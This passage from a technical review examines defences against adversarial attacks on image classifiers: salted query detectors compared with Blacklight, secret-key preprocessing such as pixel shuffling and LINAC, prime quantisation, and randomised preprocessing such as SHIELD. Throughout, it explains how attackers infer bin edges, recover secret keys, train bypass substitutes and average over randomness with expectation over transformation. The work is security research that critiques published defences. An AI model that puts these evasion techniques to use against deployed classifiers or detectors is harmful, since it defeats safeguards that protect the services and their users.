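Lee and colleagues draw the salt uniformly between 0 and 1. With whole-number pixel values and q = 80, such a salt has no effect. The first bin edge separates 79 from 80. Adding 0.6 gives 79.6 and 80.6, which the edge still separates. The same holds at every other edge and for every salt below 1, so an attacker who ignored the salt would still know exactly where the edges are.

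The formula would work under either of two readings. The pixel values might also run from 0 to 1, which would make a step of 80 levels about 0.31 and let the salt shift the edges across the whole range. Or the salt might be a fraction of a step, so that the detector adds s × q instead of s.

Even then, the formula uses a single s for the whole picture, which an attacker could identify from seven fully informative answers. The detector would need a separate salt at each position, as Blacklight has, to make its edges equally hard to learn.

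### Sampling windows and counting matches

After rounding, the detector picks a random sample of windows and counts how many it has seen before. If the count exceeds a threshold, it flags the query as similar. The settings are:

| Setting | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation step, q | 80 | 80 |
| Window length, w | 20 | 50 |
| Windows sampled per query | 45 | 75 |
| Matches needed to flag a query | More than 33 | More than 7 |

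The team chose these settings by trying many combinations on 10,000 queries for each dataset: 5,000 distinct pictures, 2,000 camera stills and 3,000 queries from the Square attack.

The detector samples a small part of a large picture. On ImageNet, its 75 windows of 50 values cover at most 3,750 of about 150,000 values, or 2.5%. An attacker who doesn't know which parts the detector samples has to disturb the whole picture.

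Blacklight flags a query only if it shares more than half its fingerprint with a single earlier query. The new detector adds up matches from the whole store, so one of a query's windows can match a query from a minute ago and another can match one from an hour ago. It stores the windows in Bloom filters, which do not record which query a window came from. The team kept up to 51 filters, presumably one for all traffic and one for each group of similar queries the detector was tracking.

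The filters' 5% error rate is high for this purpose. When a filter is full, an unrelated ImageNet picture gets an average of 3.75 accidental matches from its 75 windows and exceeds the threshold of 7 about 3% of the time. Each filter had a maximum size of 100,000. If that figure counts windows, about 1,300 ImageNet queries would fill one, and a service handling 300 million pictures a day receives that many in less than half a second. A large service would need far bigger filters than the experiment used.

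### What random rounding costs the defender

Redrawing the random adjustment means that the detector no longer encodes the same picture in the same way twice. To see how much this matters, let p be the chance that a particular pixel value moves up. Two encodings agree on that value if it moves up in both or in neither, which has probability

p² + (1 − p)² = 1 − 2p(1 − p)

A window matches only if all w of its values agree. If pixel values are spread evenly within their bins, the average of p is 1/(2w), so each value disagrees with probability of about 1/w. The chance that the whole window agrees is then

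(1 − 1/w)^w ≈ 1/e ≈ 37%

The window length cancels out, so the figure is the same for both datasets. An exact duplicate of a picture the detector has seen once should produce about 17 matches out of 45 on CIFAR-10 and about 28 out of 75 on ImageNet. The ImageNet count is well above the threshold of 7, but the CIFAR-10 count is about half the threshold of 33, so the detector would almost never recognise the duplicate on CIFAR-10.

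This calculation assumes that the detector samples the same window positions in both queries, which is the more charitable reading of the paper. Lee and colleagues say only that the detector selects windows at random. If it chose new positions each time, two CIFAR-10 queries would share about 3 to 10 positions, depending on how one reads the spacing between windows, and even a picture with no random rounding would fall far short of 33 matches. Lee and colleagues also assume the same positions for both pictures when they prove a bound on how well the sample approximates a full comparison.

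The match rate also depends on the spread of pixel values. Black areas always match because black pixels never move up, but a flat area just below a bin edge matches only about 14% of the time.

A store with many earlier copies raises the number of matches. About 60% of windows contain no upward move. Once the store holds the plain version of a window, every later plain version matches it. Beyond that, progress is slow, because a window with one upward move matches only if the same value moved up in an earlier copy. The same assumptions give these averages for CIFAR-10:

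| Earlier copies in the store | Expected matches out of 45 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17 |
| 2 | 23 |
| 5 | 28 |
| 10 | 30 |
| 20 | 32 |
| 35 | 34 |

An average query takes about 35 copies to cross the threshold. By chance, some would cross it earlier, but only two or three of the first 20. Real attack queries also differ from one another, which lowers the count further.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the published results. Lee, Fang and Chang report that the detector identified attacks on CIFAR-10 within 20 queries on average, although it needs at least 15 similar queries before it tests the scores. Their code probably differs from the printed formula, perhaps by rounding up less often.

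### Testing the scores for a trend

The similarity test also flags benign pictures that happen to look alike, so the detector passes each group of at least 15 similar queries to a second test. The second test takes the class predicted for the first picture in the group and tracks the classifier's score for that class through the later pictures.

In an attack, each query builds on earlier answers, so the score tends to drift. Lee and colleagues expect the scores of camera stills to fluctuate without a pattern. They use the Ljung–Box test, a standard statistical check of whether values in a series depend on earlier ones. The detector raises an alarm if the pattern is so strong that independent scores would produce one like it less than 2.5% of the time. With this cutoff, the detector caught every Square attack sequence of 15 queries in calibration and wrongly flagged 2% of honest sequences.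 With a stricter cutoff of 1%, it caught only 52% of the attacks.

Because the detector waits for 15 queries, a fast attack may succeed before it responds. In *AdvQDet*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that Square needed only 17 queries on average to fool an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier. Attackers can also partly control the order of their queries, since many attacks send batches in which no query depends on the answer to another. Shuffling a batch might hide a trend, but Lee, Fang and Chang do not test this.

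The score test also checks only the groups that the similarity test passes on, so an attacker who keeps the queries different enough to avoid the similarity test avoids the score test too.

An earlier detector, *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024), instead analyses sequences by linking each query to the most similar earlier one and adding up the similarities across the linked group. A small neural network then uses the group's shape to classify it as an attack or not. In one OARS attack on ImageNet, every query stayed below the threshold for individual similarity, but the detector still caught the group because its total similarity kept growing. Across four image datasets, OARS attacks succeeded against this detector 4% of the time on average, compared with 78% against Blacklight. On colour pictures, it used PIHA's features, so its advantage came from following whole sequences and not from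 salted rounding.

### Detection of ordinary attacks

Lee and colleagues tested five attacks that take no account of the new detector: Boundary, HSJA, Square, SimBA and a version of HSJA that other researchers had designed to evade Blacklight. They generated attacks on 20 pictures and inserted the first 50 queries of each into a stream of 5,000 ordinary pictures and 2,000 camera stills. They compared their detector with Blacklight at its recommended settings and with a version of Blacklight that they had tuned for accuracy. The table gives the range over the five attacks:

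| Pictures and detector | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Blacklight | 87% to 100% | 21% to 47% |
| CIFAR-10, tuned Blacklight | 58% to 73% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, new detector | 100% | 0% |
| ImageNet, Blacklight | 83% to 98% | 37% to 49% |
| ImageNet, tuned Blacklight | 42% to 61% | 0% |
| ImageNet, new detector | 98% to 100% | 3% to 9% |

The abstract gives 6% as the new detector's highest false positive rate, but 6% is its average on ImageNet.

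The meaning of these rates is unclear. For this experiment, the paper defines the false positive rate as the share of flagged queries that are honest, and the true positive rate as the share that belong to an attack. Those shares would add up to 100%, but the reported rates don't. The true positive rate must therefore be the usual one, the share of attack queries that the detector caught. The false positive rate could follow the paper's definition or the usual one, the share of honest queries that were flagged. Suppose the detector flagged all 1,000 attack queries. If 6% of the flagged queries were honest, it wrongly flagged about 64 pictures, or 0.9% of the honest traffic. If it flagged 6% of the honest traffic, it wrongly flagged 420 pictures.

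A second experiment avoids this problem by counting whole sequences. The team made 100 sequences of each of four kinds, each with 50 queries, and counted how many each detector flagged. The first number in each cell is for CIFAR-10 and the second for ImageNet:

| Kind of sequence | Blacklight | Tuned Blacklight | New detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 100, 100 | 53, 41 | 100, 100 |
| Unrelated pictures | 0, 18 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
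| One picture with varying noise | 97, 76 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Successive camera stills | 100, 96 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The comparison with Blacklight is the best evidence for the new design. Tuning Blacklight to ignore camera stills made it miss about half the attacks, while the new detector separated attacks from stills perfectly. (The paper reports accuracies of 26% and 28% for standard Blacklight, but its counts give 51% and 53%.) The comparison puts Blacklight at a disadvantage because a single similar pair is enough to flag a sequence, but *Query Provenance Analysis* confirms the weakness. In its tests, Blacklight flagged 32% of honest frames from YouTube videos of faces, compared with 0.23% for the detector that paper proposes.

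It was the score test that cleared the stills and the noisy copies, since both kinds of sequence are full of similar pictures. But attacks such as NES and HSJA also send batches of noisy copies of one picture to choose their next step. An attack that spent most of its queries on large batches might therefore look harmless for longer than the attacks in this test did.

The results on noisy copies suggest that the salt had no effect. The paper gives the noise a standard deviation of 0.1. If this meant 10% of the pixel range, or about 25 levels, two copies would share almost no windows and Blacklight would have flagged hardly any sequences. It flagged 97 of the 100 CIFAR-10 sequences, so the noise was probably a tenth of one level, which disappears when the detector rounds the picture. In that case, the program stored pixels on a scale from 0 to 255, where a salt between 0 and 1 does nothing,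 and what the experiments call salted randomised quantisation was only random rounding.

### OARS with and without the salt

Lee and colleagues tested whether random rounding helps against an adaptive attacker. They ran OARS, which measures a detector's tolerance from its rejections, against the similarity test alone, with either random rounding or ordinary fixed rounding. The table shows how much noise OARS estimated it would need, in pixel levels. The noise is given as the largest change in either direction for HSJA and as the standard deviation for Boundary.

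| Attack and pictures | Blacklight | New detector, fixed rounding | New detector, salted randomised rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSJA, CIFAR-10 | 6.5 | 14.9 | 13.7 |
| HSJA, ImageNet | 8.1 | 20.0 | 17.9 |
| Boundary, CIFAR-10 | 4.0 | 8.5 | 8.1 |
| Boundary, ImageNet | 4.7 | 9.0 | 8.8 |

Neither attack succeeded against the new detector with either kind of rounding. Fixed rounding had already reduced OARS's success rate to zero, so the experiment provides no evidence that the salt or the random rounding stops OARS.

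The detector's tolerance did roughly double compared with Blacklight's. Lee, Fang and Chang attribute this mainly to the larger quantisation step, but that can't be the whole explanation on CIFAR-10. There the new detector needs 34 matches out of 45, which is stricter than Blacklight's requirement. By the window-survival formula, its tolerance against a single earlier query would be only about 1.1 levels, compared with 1.7 for Blacklight. Counting matches from the whole store probably accounts for much of the increase.

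The estimated noise was 2% to 10% smaller with the new rounding in all four comparisons. Lee and colleagues argue that these estimates are too low, and so do not show that the attacker needs less noise to get past the detector. Random rounding makes some similar queries look different while OARS is taking its measurements, so OARS chooses too little noise and has queries rejected later.

The calculation for repeated copies gives this explanation some support. As the store fills up, the expected number of matches on CIFAR-10 rises from 17 to 34, so a tolerance measured early in an attack would be too low later. But random rounding reduces the number of matches at every stage, which could lower the detector's tolerance throughout. The team could have separated the two effects by attacking the salted version with the larger noise estimated for fixed rounding. The differences may also be partly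 due to chance, since the paper gives no margin of error for these estimates, and four comparisons with no real difference would all point the same way one time in eight.

Each success rate comes from only 20 pictures. With no successes in 20 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. The paper also doesn't state a perturbation budget. The team writes in the discussion that OARS produces adversarial examples only with a substantial amount of noise, but reports in the results that no attempt succeeded within 50,000 queries. It is unclear whether the attacks found no misclassified pictures or only ones that the team considered too distorted.

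### The conflict with earlier OARS results

A bigger problem is the failure of the same attacks against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, which another study makes even harder to explain:

| Study | HSJA, CIFAR-10 | Boundary, CIFAR-10 | HSJA, ImageNet | Boundary, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 82% | 98% | 50% | 38% |
| Wang and colleagues | 100% | 100% | 93% | 37% |
| Lee and colleagues | 0% | 0% | 35% | 55% |

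Wang and colleagues ran their own tests on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and 100 ImageNet pictures, with a perturbation budget of 0.05 and up to 100,000 queries. OARS beats Blacklight on CIFAR-10 in both their study and the 2023 one, although their HSJA may have had an easier goal than the 2023 version, which had to produce one particular wrong label. The OARS results against Blacklight in *Query Provenance Analysis* are identical to the 2023 figures for these attacks, so they were probably copied and don't count as a third confirmation.

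Successful attacks in the 2023 study needed only a few thousand queries, so the limit of 50,000 doesn't explain the zeros. But Boundary, like HSJA, seems to have been unusually slow in the 2026 tests. Lee and colleagues report that it needed 30,000 to 35,000 queries without any defence, but they don't break this figure down by dataset. On CIFAR-10, the same attack needed 592 queries in Wang and colleagues' tests and 605 in *Query Provenance Analysis*.

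The two CIFAR-10 results of zero successes against the new detector are weak evidence, because an attack that can't beat Blacklight on CIFAR-10 is a poor test of any other detector there. The ImageNet results are stronger evidence, because there the attacks beat Blacklight 7 and 11 times out of 20 but failed every time against the new detector. Chance is very unlikely to explain that difference. The new similarity test therefore does seem harder for these two attacks to beat on large images, with or without its salt.

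Both attacks use only labels, and an attack that uses scores might do better. The new detector's estimated tolerance on CIFAR-10 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 8 levels, well below the minimum of 13 that Feng and colleagues set for NES. NES would probably pass the similarity test without measuring the tolerance, and it would then never reach the score test. Lee and colleagues did not try OARS with NES or any other attack that uses scores.

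A detector can also stop OARS without secret rounding. The detector of Wang and colleagues, which doesn't round pixels, compares pictures using a neural network trained to recognise altered copies of the same picture, even deliberately disguised ones. All six OARS attacks failed against it on both datasets, and it detected them after about three queries on average. However, Wang and colleagues didn't measure false positives, so their results don't show whether the detector would wrongly flag honest users.

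The salt is meant for attackers who aim at bin edges, but the OARS test doesn't include any. Lee and colleagues had beaten Blacklight with such an attack, which moves one pixel value in each window-length stretch by a full step, but they report no test of it against their own detector. It would probably do worse there, for reasons unrelated to the salt. A full step in the new detector is 80 levels, which raises the averaged L2 distance on CIFAR-10 from 0.044 to 0.070. The attack also relies on any two queries having few windows in common, but the new detector counts matches from the whole store. One value in a 20-value window can be moved up or down by a full step in only 40 ways, and after a few hundred queries the store would hold nearly all of the resulting windows for every sampled window that lines up with one of the attacker's stretches.

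## Preprocessing selected by a long-lived secret key

Some defences use a secret key to transform the picture before it reaches the classifier, whereas Blacklight's salt leaves that picture unchanged. The operator chooses a key, transforms every training picture with it, trains the network on the results, and then transforms each incoming query in the same way. An attacker without the key can't calculate what the network receives, which should make it hard to work out which pixel changes would cause a misclassification. These defences keep no record of past queries, so their protection depends entirely on the key.

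### Shuffling the whole picture

Taran and colleagues thought that earlier defences failed because attackers could learn everything the defender knew. A secret key gives the defender information that the attacker lacks. They also required that the transformation not depend on the training data, because otherwise an attacker with the same data could learn it. They allowed the attacker to see the classifier's labels but never the transformed pictures, which would make the key easy to find.

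Their experiments used a secret reordering of all 784 pixels in a 28 × 28 picture. Each classifier (each self-driving car, in their example) has its own reordering and uses it for every picture.

To prevent guessing, they require a key with at least as much entropy, or information content, as the picture. A reordering of 784 pixels meets this requirement because it holds log₂(784!) ≈ 6,400 bits, just over the 6,272 bits of an uncompressed picture. But 128 bits would already make guessing infeasible. The extra length would matter for a one-time pad, a cipher that is perfectly secret if its key is as long as the message and never reused, but this defence uses the same key on every picture.

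The team tested two attacks that use a network's internals: FGSM, which takes a single step, and the slower Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that works. The table shows how often the classifiers were wrong:

| Pictures and attack | Ordinary classifier, clean | Ordinary classifier, attacked | Shuffled, clean | Shuffled, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | 1% | 100% | 3% | 9% to 15% |
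| MNIST, FGSM | 1% | 92% | 1.4% | 18% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), Carlini–Wagner | 7.5% | 100% | 11.5% | 12% to 13% |
| Fashion-MNIST, FGSM | 8.6% | 61% | 11.2% | 27.5% |

The team seems to have made the adversarial images using the ordinary network and then tested them on the shuffled one. If so, the results show only that an attack on one network often fails on another. Nobody in these experiments tried to learn the key or work around it. The paper gives no results for a leaked key, but an attacker with the key and the network's weights could compute adversarial changes as easily as against an undefended network, since a reordering is simple to undo.

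Shuffling also works badly on photographs, because image-recognition networks rely on neighbouring pixels staying together. In *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, AprilPyone and Kiya (2020) measured accuracy on clean images with shuffling at 65% on CIFAR-10 and 10% on ImageNet, compared with 95% and 74% without a defence.

### One key for every block

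AprilPyone and Kiya keep the picture's layout by cutting it into small blocks and transforming each block in the same way. A block of 4 × 4 colour pixels has 48 values. They tried three transformations:

- **Pixel shuffling** reorders the 48 values.
- **Bit flipping** inverts a secret half of them, so that a value x becomes 255 − x.
- **FFX encryption** replaces a secret half of them with numbers from a lookup table, which depends on a password.

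The key has to fit within one block, so a larger picture doesn't allow a longer key. *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (2020), which introduced the shuffling version, reports n! possible keys for a block of n pixels.

The main test used PGD, a stronger, repeated form of FGSM, with changes of up to 8 levels per pixel value. The attacker had the network's weights but used a guessed key. In a further test, the attacker searched for the key, using the network's accuracy to judge each guess. The results on CIFAR-10 were:

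| Transformation | Possible keys | Clean accuracy | PGD success, guessed key | PGD success after key search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 95.5% | 100% | – |
| Pixel shuffling | 10⁶¹ | 91.8% | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| Bit flipping | 3 × 10¹³ | 93.4% | 4.6% | 77.8% |
| FFX encryption | 3 × 10¹³, plus the password | 92.3% | 2.0% | 3.3% |

On ImageNet, the keyed networks lost less than two percentage points of clean accuracy, and PGD with a guessed key succeeded at most 6.6% of the time.

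The search broke bit flipping with at most about 11,000 guesses out of 32 trillion possible keys. A guess that gets most of the flips right gives the network nearly correct pictures, so the attacker can use the network's accuracy to tell whether the guesses are improving. The number of keys is a poor measure of security if a nearly correct key works almost as well as the right one.

The search failed against FFX encryption, even though FFX has just as many ways to choose half the values. The attacker used an arbitrary password, reasoning that the password didn't matter. But a different password gives a different lookup table, so the search may have failed because the attacker didn't have the real password. The result is therefore little evidence of how well the choice of values was hidden.

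With blocks of 2 × 2 pixels, bit flipping has 924 possible keys, few enough for an attacker to try them all. This version had the highest clean accuracy of any in the study, 95.3%.

### A random seed as the key

Pixel shuffling survived the key search, but a later attack defeated it without finding the key. In *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022) gave their attacker the network's weights and training data. The attacker trained a small substitute for the secret step so that the network would classify ordinary pictures correctly, then attacked the substitute and network together. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the accuracy of a classifier protected by pixel shuffling from 97% to zero.

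An attacker with the weights could train such a "bypass" without seeing the transformed pictures, which Taran's team had argued was impossible. Rusu's team did not test an attacker who had the key, but knowing it could only help the attacker, so accuracy would also be zero if the key leaked.

Rusu and colleagues also designed their own defence, LINAC, which is harder to imitate. For each picture, LINAC trains a tiny neural network to predict the colour at any position. It stops the training early, so the network learns the picture only roughly. At each pixel, LINAC then reads 256 numbers from the network's middle layer and passes them to the classifier in place of the three colour values.

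The key is a 64-bit random seed that sets the tiny network's starting weights and the order in which it receives the pixels. The seed stays the same for every picture, so a given picture always produces the same numbers. An uncompressed CIFAR-10 picture takes up 24,576 bits, so the key is far shorter than Taran's team asked for.

With the right key, the classifier labelled 93% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Across 100,000 random wrong keys, its accuracy averaged about 30%, and the best wrong key reached 57% on a sample of 100 images. Random guessing among ten classes would give 10%, so preprocessing with a wrong key still preserves some useful information, but not enough for a wrong key to be a practical substitute for the right one.

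The team then tried to defeat LINAC without the key. The table shows how many test pictures the classifier still got right. The changes were limited to 8 levels per pixel value in the L∞ column, and to a total L2 distance of 0.5 (with pixel values from 0 to 1) in the other:

| What the attacker used to prepare the changes | L∞ limit | L2 limit |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary classifier | 82% | 86% |
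| Ten LINAC classifiers with wrong keys | 76% | 83% |
| Ten classifiers trained on LINAC's rough copies of the pictures | 51% | 72% |
| A classifier trained to resist L2 attacks | 39% | 72% |
| All of these, plus one trained to resist L∞ attacks | 37% | 68% |
| A trained substitute for the secret step | 35% | 61% |

The first row alone would make LINAC look very strong. Better attacks more than halved that figure under the L∞ limit, and even 35% is probably too high. In each of the last two rows, a picture counts as safe if it survived every attack in that row, but the paper doesn't report how many pictures survived the attacks in both rows.

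The substitute classified clean pictures correctly 95% of the time, slightly better than LINAC with the real key. Anyone who steals the network's weights can therefore use the network without the key. PGD reduced the substitute's accuracy to zero. Rusu and colleagues conclude that the classifier has no robustness of its own and that LINAC only makes attacks harder to calculate. They do not report LINAC's accuracy against attackers who know the key, although they print the key in an appendix.

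### Why predictions expose a classifier's key

A classifier's key affects every label, while Blacklight's salt affects only whether Blacklight accepts or rejects a query. The classifier also doesn't store past queries, so an attacker can directly compare its outputs for two nearly identical pictures.

*A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (Carlini, 2023) shows how much this can reveal. AI-Guardian covers part of each picture with a secret pattern, classifies the result and then translates the label back using a secret reordering of the classes. Its designers published the underlying network but kept the pattern, its position and the class order on their server, and argued that "attackers need to hack the server to obtain it".

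Carlini recovered all three secrets using the public network and the class scores that the defended version returned. Changing a covered pixel does not affect the scores, so an attacker can tell from them which pixels the pattern covers. On 28 × 28 handwritten digits, 785 queries were enough, and each part of the recovery worked perfectly on 100 test models. AI-Guardian's accuracy under attack fell from a claimed 98% to 8%. GPT-4 wrote all the attack code, following Carlini's instructions.

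A service that returns only labels reveals less per query, but the minimum number of queries is still small. With ten classes, a label carries at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. By the counting argument used earlier for salts, an attacker would need at least 20 labels to identify LINAC's seed, 62 for the block-shuffling key and about 1,900 for Taran's reordering. Real attacks would need more. LINAC's seed has additional protection because training scrambles its effect so thoroughly that there may be no better way to find it than trying the 18 billion billion possible seeds one by one.

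But an attacker who can query the service doesn't need the key, because the service applies it to every picture it receives. A query-based attack can treat the secret step and the network as a single unknown classifier. Shuffling and bit flipping don't change the distance between two pictures, so such an attack should work about as well as it would without a key.

The experiments on blocks and on LINAC don't test this. AprilPyone and Kiya ran attacks that use only the model's answers, but the attacker had to supply a key and didn't have the right one. That matches one use they propose, in which customers send their key with each picture, much like a password. It doesn't cover a dishonest customer in that setting, or the other use they propose, in which the provider holds the key. Rusu and colleagues also assume that the attacker never sees the protected classifier's answers, so their results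 apply to someone who has stolen the weights, not to an ordinary user of a web service.

A leaked key is also harder to replace than a salt, because the classifier has to learn the new transformation. Rusu and colleagues trained their classifier for 1,000 passes through the data. Starting from an existing network, as in *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model* (2023), should shorten the training.

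### Rounding to prime numbers

Prime quantisation, from *Provable Adversarial Detection*, reintroduces a secret into the detector. It resembles Blacklight's salted rounding but uses the secret for a different purpose.

The detector scales each pixel value x, which lies between 0 and 1, to a whole number n = ⌊x × 10ᵏ⌋. It then finds the prime numbers on either side of n. A secret bit, fixed separately for each pixel value in the picture, tells it whether to round down or up. In the paper's example, k is 2 and a pixel of 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41. If the secret bit is 0, the result is 37, and if it is 1, the result is 41. Both the pattern of rounding and the position of the edges show up in a few neighbouring values, assuming that primes stay as they are:

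| Scaled value | Secret bit 0 | Secret bit 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 37 | 37 |
| 38 | 37 | 41 |
| 39 | 37 | 41 |
| 40 | 37 | 41 |
| 41 | 41 | 41 |
| 42 | 41 | 43 |
| 43 | 43 | 43 |

The bit changes the rounded values of 38, 39 and 40 but barely moves the bin edges. Each edge lies just below a prime when the bit is 0 and just above it when the bit is 1. Moving a pixel from 38 to 40 therefore never changes its rounded value, and moving it from 40 to 42 always does. An attacker can predict both without knowing the bit, because the primes are public. According to the paper's theorems, whether a change can cross into another bin depends on the distance to the nearest prime, "for any secret bit".

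Blacklight's salt hides the positions of the bin edges. The prime detector's bits only choose each bin's label, so if Blacklight used prime rounding, two pictures would match whenever their pixels fell in the same bins. The bits would stop an attacker from computing the hashes, but Blacklight's hash salt already does that.

The paper also treats k as secret, but an attacker has few sensible values to try, as with an unsalted quantisation step. The experiments use values from 3 to 8.

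At most of these settings, rounding barely changes the image. With k = 4, one pixel level is about 39 units wide, while the largest gap between primes below 10,000 is 36, so rounding never moves a pixel by a full level, and even a one-level change by an attacker always crosses an edge. With k = 8, rounding moves a pixel by less than a thousandth of a level. Yet the detector's average accuracy stayed between 95.4% and 95.7% from k = 3 to k = 8. If the program follows the printed formula, neither the secret bits nor the primes can contribute much to that accuracy.

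Another experiment in the paper seems to contradict this. Prime rounding gave 94% accuracy, compared with 61% to 62% for evenly spaced, logarithmic and Fibonacci bins. Kaul and colleagues take this as evidence that secret prime rounding is essential, but the comparison changed the bins without testing whether secrecy mattered. It is also hard to see why the choice of bins should make so much difference when barely rounding the inputs works just as well.

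### Comparing two views of a picture

The detector compares two descriptions of the same picture: the features that the classifier's network extracts from it, and its prime-rounded pixels. It doesn't compare a query with earlier queries. If an attacker changes a cat picture slightly so that the network labels it a bus, its features move close to those of bus pictures. Its pixels hardly change, so in pixel space it stays near the same pictures as before.

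To measure this mismatch, the detector finds the picture's eight nearest reference pictures in each space. It compares the two groups using the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which pairs up the members of the groups so that the distances within one group agree as closely as possible with those in the other:

GW² = min over γ of Σ |d_Z(i, j) − d_P(i′, j′)|² γ(i, i′) γ(j, j′)

Here d_Z is distance in feature space, d_P is distance in rounded-pixel space, and γ(i, i′) is how strongly the pairing links member i of the first group with member i′ of the second. The result is the disagreement that no pairing can remove. The detector compares the groups' class labels in a similar way and also measures how much the mix of labels differs. It repeats all three measurements with a few points that summarise the whole training set. A support vector machine, which is a standard classifier, then uses the six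 numbers to decide whether the picture is adversarial.

On CIFAR-10, the detector classified pictures as clean or adversarial with over 95% accuracy for 12 of 13 attacks. Accuracy was 85.7% for the other attack, blurring, because it changes both descriptions in similar ways.

### An attacker who averages over the secret bits

The attacker in the adaptive test, who lacks only the secret bits, looks for a picture x that does well on average over random guesses at them, drawn evenly or with a bias such as 30% or 70%:

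maximise loss(x, y) − λ × average over b of C(x, x₀; b)

The loss is high when the classifier no longer gives the correct label y. C measures how far the picture's two descriptions have moved from those of the original x₀ for a given set of bits b. λ sets how much weight the attacker puts on keeping that distance small. A second version of the attack counts movement in the network's features twice.

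The detector still achieved 84% to 90% across CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters), compared with about 98% on all three against ordinary PGD. Taking the defence into account therefore helped the attacker, but the detector still detected most attacks.

These results are weak evidence about the value of the secret. Averaging over the bits would be a real handicap for an attacker if different bits required different changes to the image, as different salts do in Blacklight. Here the bits barely move the edges, so an attacker who knew the bits would probably do only slightly better.

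The attack's two goals also conflict. The classifier computes its label from the network's features, so changing the label requires changing those features, but the attack penalises any change in them. The second version doubles that penalty. A picture can evade the detector without keeping its original features, as long as its neighbours in the two spaces agree as well as a clean picture's would. An attack that optimised directly for this agreement would be a harder test.

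## Preprocessing redrawn at random for every input

A service that redraws its preprocessing for every query has no salt for an attacker to recover and no key to replace. It might crop each picture at a random place, compress it by a random amount or add random noise before passing it to the classifier.

But the distribution of the random choices stays the same, and an attacker can work with that. *Stochastic Security* (2020) defines the defended classifier accordingly. If f is the network and T(x) is the randomly transformed picture, the defence as a whole is

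F(x) = E[f(T(x))]

where E stands for the average over all the random choices. F always gives the same output for the same picture. An attacker who can estimate it well is back to attacking an ordinary classifier.

### What averaging costs the attacker

Suppose an attacker wants to know which of two candidate pictures gets the higher score for a wrong label. Their true averages differ by 0.02, and the random preprocessing makes each answer vary with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average of m independent answers has a standard deviation of

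0.1 / √m

so quadrupling the number of queries halves the error:

| Queries per picture | Error of the average | Chance of choosing the better picture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 56% |
| 25 | 0.02 | 76% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 92% |
| 400 | 0.005 | 99.8% |

An attack that makes 500 such comparisons needs 1,000 queries if it queries each picture once, and 100,000 if it queries each picture a hundred times. But the attack doesn't have to get every comparison right. A search that picks the better candidate 56% of the time still moves in the right direction on average.

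An attacker can detect the randomness by sending the same picture twice and getting different results. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) simulates an attacker who repeats every probe and discards those with inconsistent results. Discarding them raised the effective attack rate by 16.7%.

### Expectation over transformation

An attacker who has the network's weights can do the averaging offline, without sending any queries. The standard method is expectation over transformation (EOT), from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. They weren't attacking a defence. They wanted adversarial objects that would keep fooling a classifier as the camera angle and lighting changed. EOT looks for the picture x′ that solves

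maximise E[log P(y | t(x′))] − λ E[d(t(x′), t(x))]

Here x is the original picture, y is the wrong label the attacker wants, P is the probability the classifier gives that label, and t is a random transformation. The distance d measures how different the two pictures look after the transformation, and λ sets how heavily that difference is penalised. Both averages are over the draws of t.

The attacker can't compute these averages exactly, but a sample is enough to estimate them. The slope of an average equals the average of the slopes, so at each step the attacker draws some transformations, calculates how the pixels should change for each one, and averages those changes.

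Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues altered 1,000 ImageNet pictures to make a classifier give a chosen wrong label despite random rotation, rescaling, shifting, brightness changes and noise. Over 1,000 new draws for each picture, the classifier gave that label 96.4% of the time on average. They also 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface pattern, which the classifier called a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and a turtle in two. A wider range of transformations generally required larger changes, so randomness does use up part of an attacker's perturbation budget.

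*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) then used EOT to attack defences. The attacker knew the network and the distribution of the random choices, but not the actual draws. Two of the defences randomly transformed or rescaled ImageNet images, and the attack reduced the accuracy of both to 0%.

### Random compression: SHIELD

*Shield* (2018) introduced a defence that is closer to random quantisation. JPEG compression rounds a picture's frequency components, and rounds them more coarsely at lower quality settings. The defence cuts each picture into blocks and compresses each block at a randomly chosen quality of 20, 40, 60 or 80. Four networks, each retrained on pictures compressed at one of those settings, then vote on the label.

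In the original tests, an attacker who knew only the type of network reduced accuracy by 16.3% with SHIELD and by 57.2% without it. The designers wrote that SHIELD was "not a panacea" and that operators should combine it with other defences.

A year later, five of the designers joined an outside researcher to test it against better-informed attackers. Cornelius, Das and colleagues (2019), in *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models*, used 1,000 ImageNet pictures and allowed changes of up to 16 levels per pixel value. The attacker aimed for the label that the networks considered least likely, which is about the hardest goal available:

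| What the attacker had | Got the chosen label | Pictures still labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 63.3% |
| The type of network only | 0% | 38.1% |
| Also the compression settings, but not the weights | 0% | 21.4% |
| Everything except the random draws | 64.3% | 1.7% |

The fully informed attack averaged over the four networks and over four versions of each picture, one for each quality setting. It did not account for the setting varying from block to block. A picture with only 100 blocks has 4¹⁰⁰ possible combinations of settings, or about 10⁶⁰, but averaging over four of them was enough. Having many random variants gives little protection if a change that works on a few of them tends to work on the rest.

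Training the four networks from scratch, instead of starting them all from the same network, reduced how often the attacker got the chosen label to 48.9%, but accuracy hardly improved, at 2.2%.

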